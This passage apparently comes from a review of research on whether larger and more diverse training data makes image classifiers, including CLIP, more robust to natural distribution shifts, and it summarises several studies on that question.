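Developers can't target kinds of input that they haven't thought of, but a broader collection of training data may include them anyway. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions to see whether any training method made networks more accurate on new collections of real photographs than their ordinary test accuracy would predict. Most methods, including ones that helped with artificial corruptions, did not. Training on larger and more diverse data produced this gain in several cases, but most of the drop in accuracy remained.

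Size and diversity usually increase together, and later studies tried to separate them. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined why CLIP loses much less accuracy on new collections than earlier networks. The researchers varied the training set's size and source, the use of captions and the training method, and concluded that its more diverse training data was the main cause. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compared six sources of captioned web pictures. No source was best for every test collection, and networks trained on a mix of sources were often less robust than one trained on the best single source.

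Diversity doesn't always matter more than quantity. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, pretrained networks on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on wildlife-camera pictures. Using a quarter as many ImageNet classes, with four times as many pictures of each, made no difference to robustness at new cameras, but using fewer pictures overall reduced it. But in Su and colleagues' test, training on more subtypes made networks much more accurate on unseen ones, even with the same number of pictures. Variety within each labelled class helped these networks more because they had to apply the labels they had learned directly to new subtypes. The ImageNet networks gained less from a wider range of pretraining classes because they later learned a different task.
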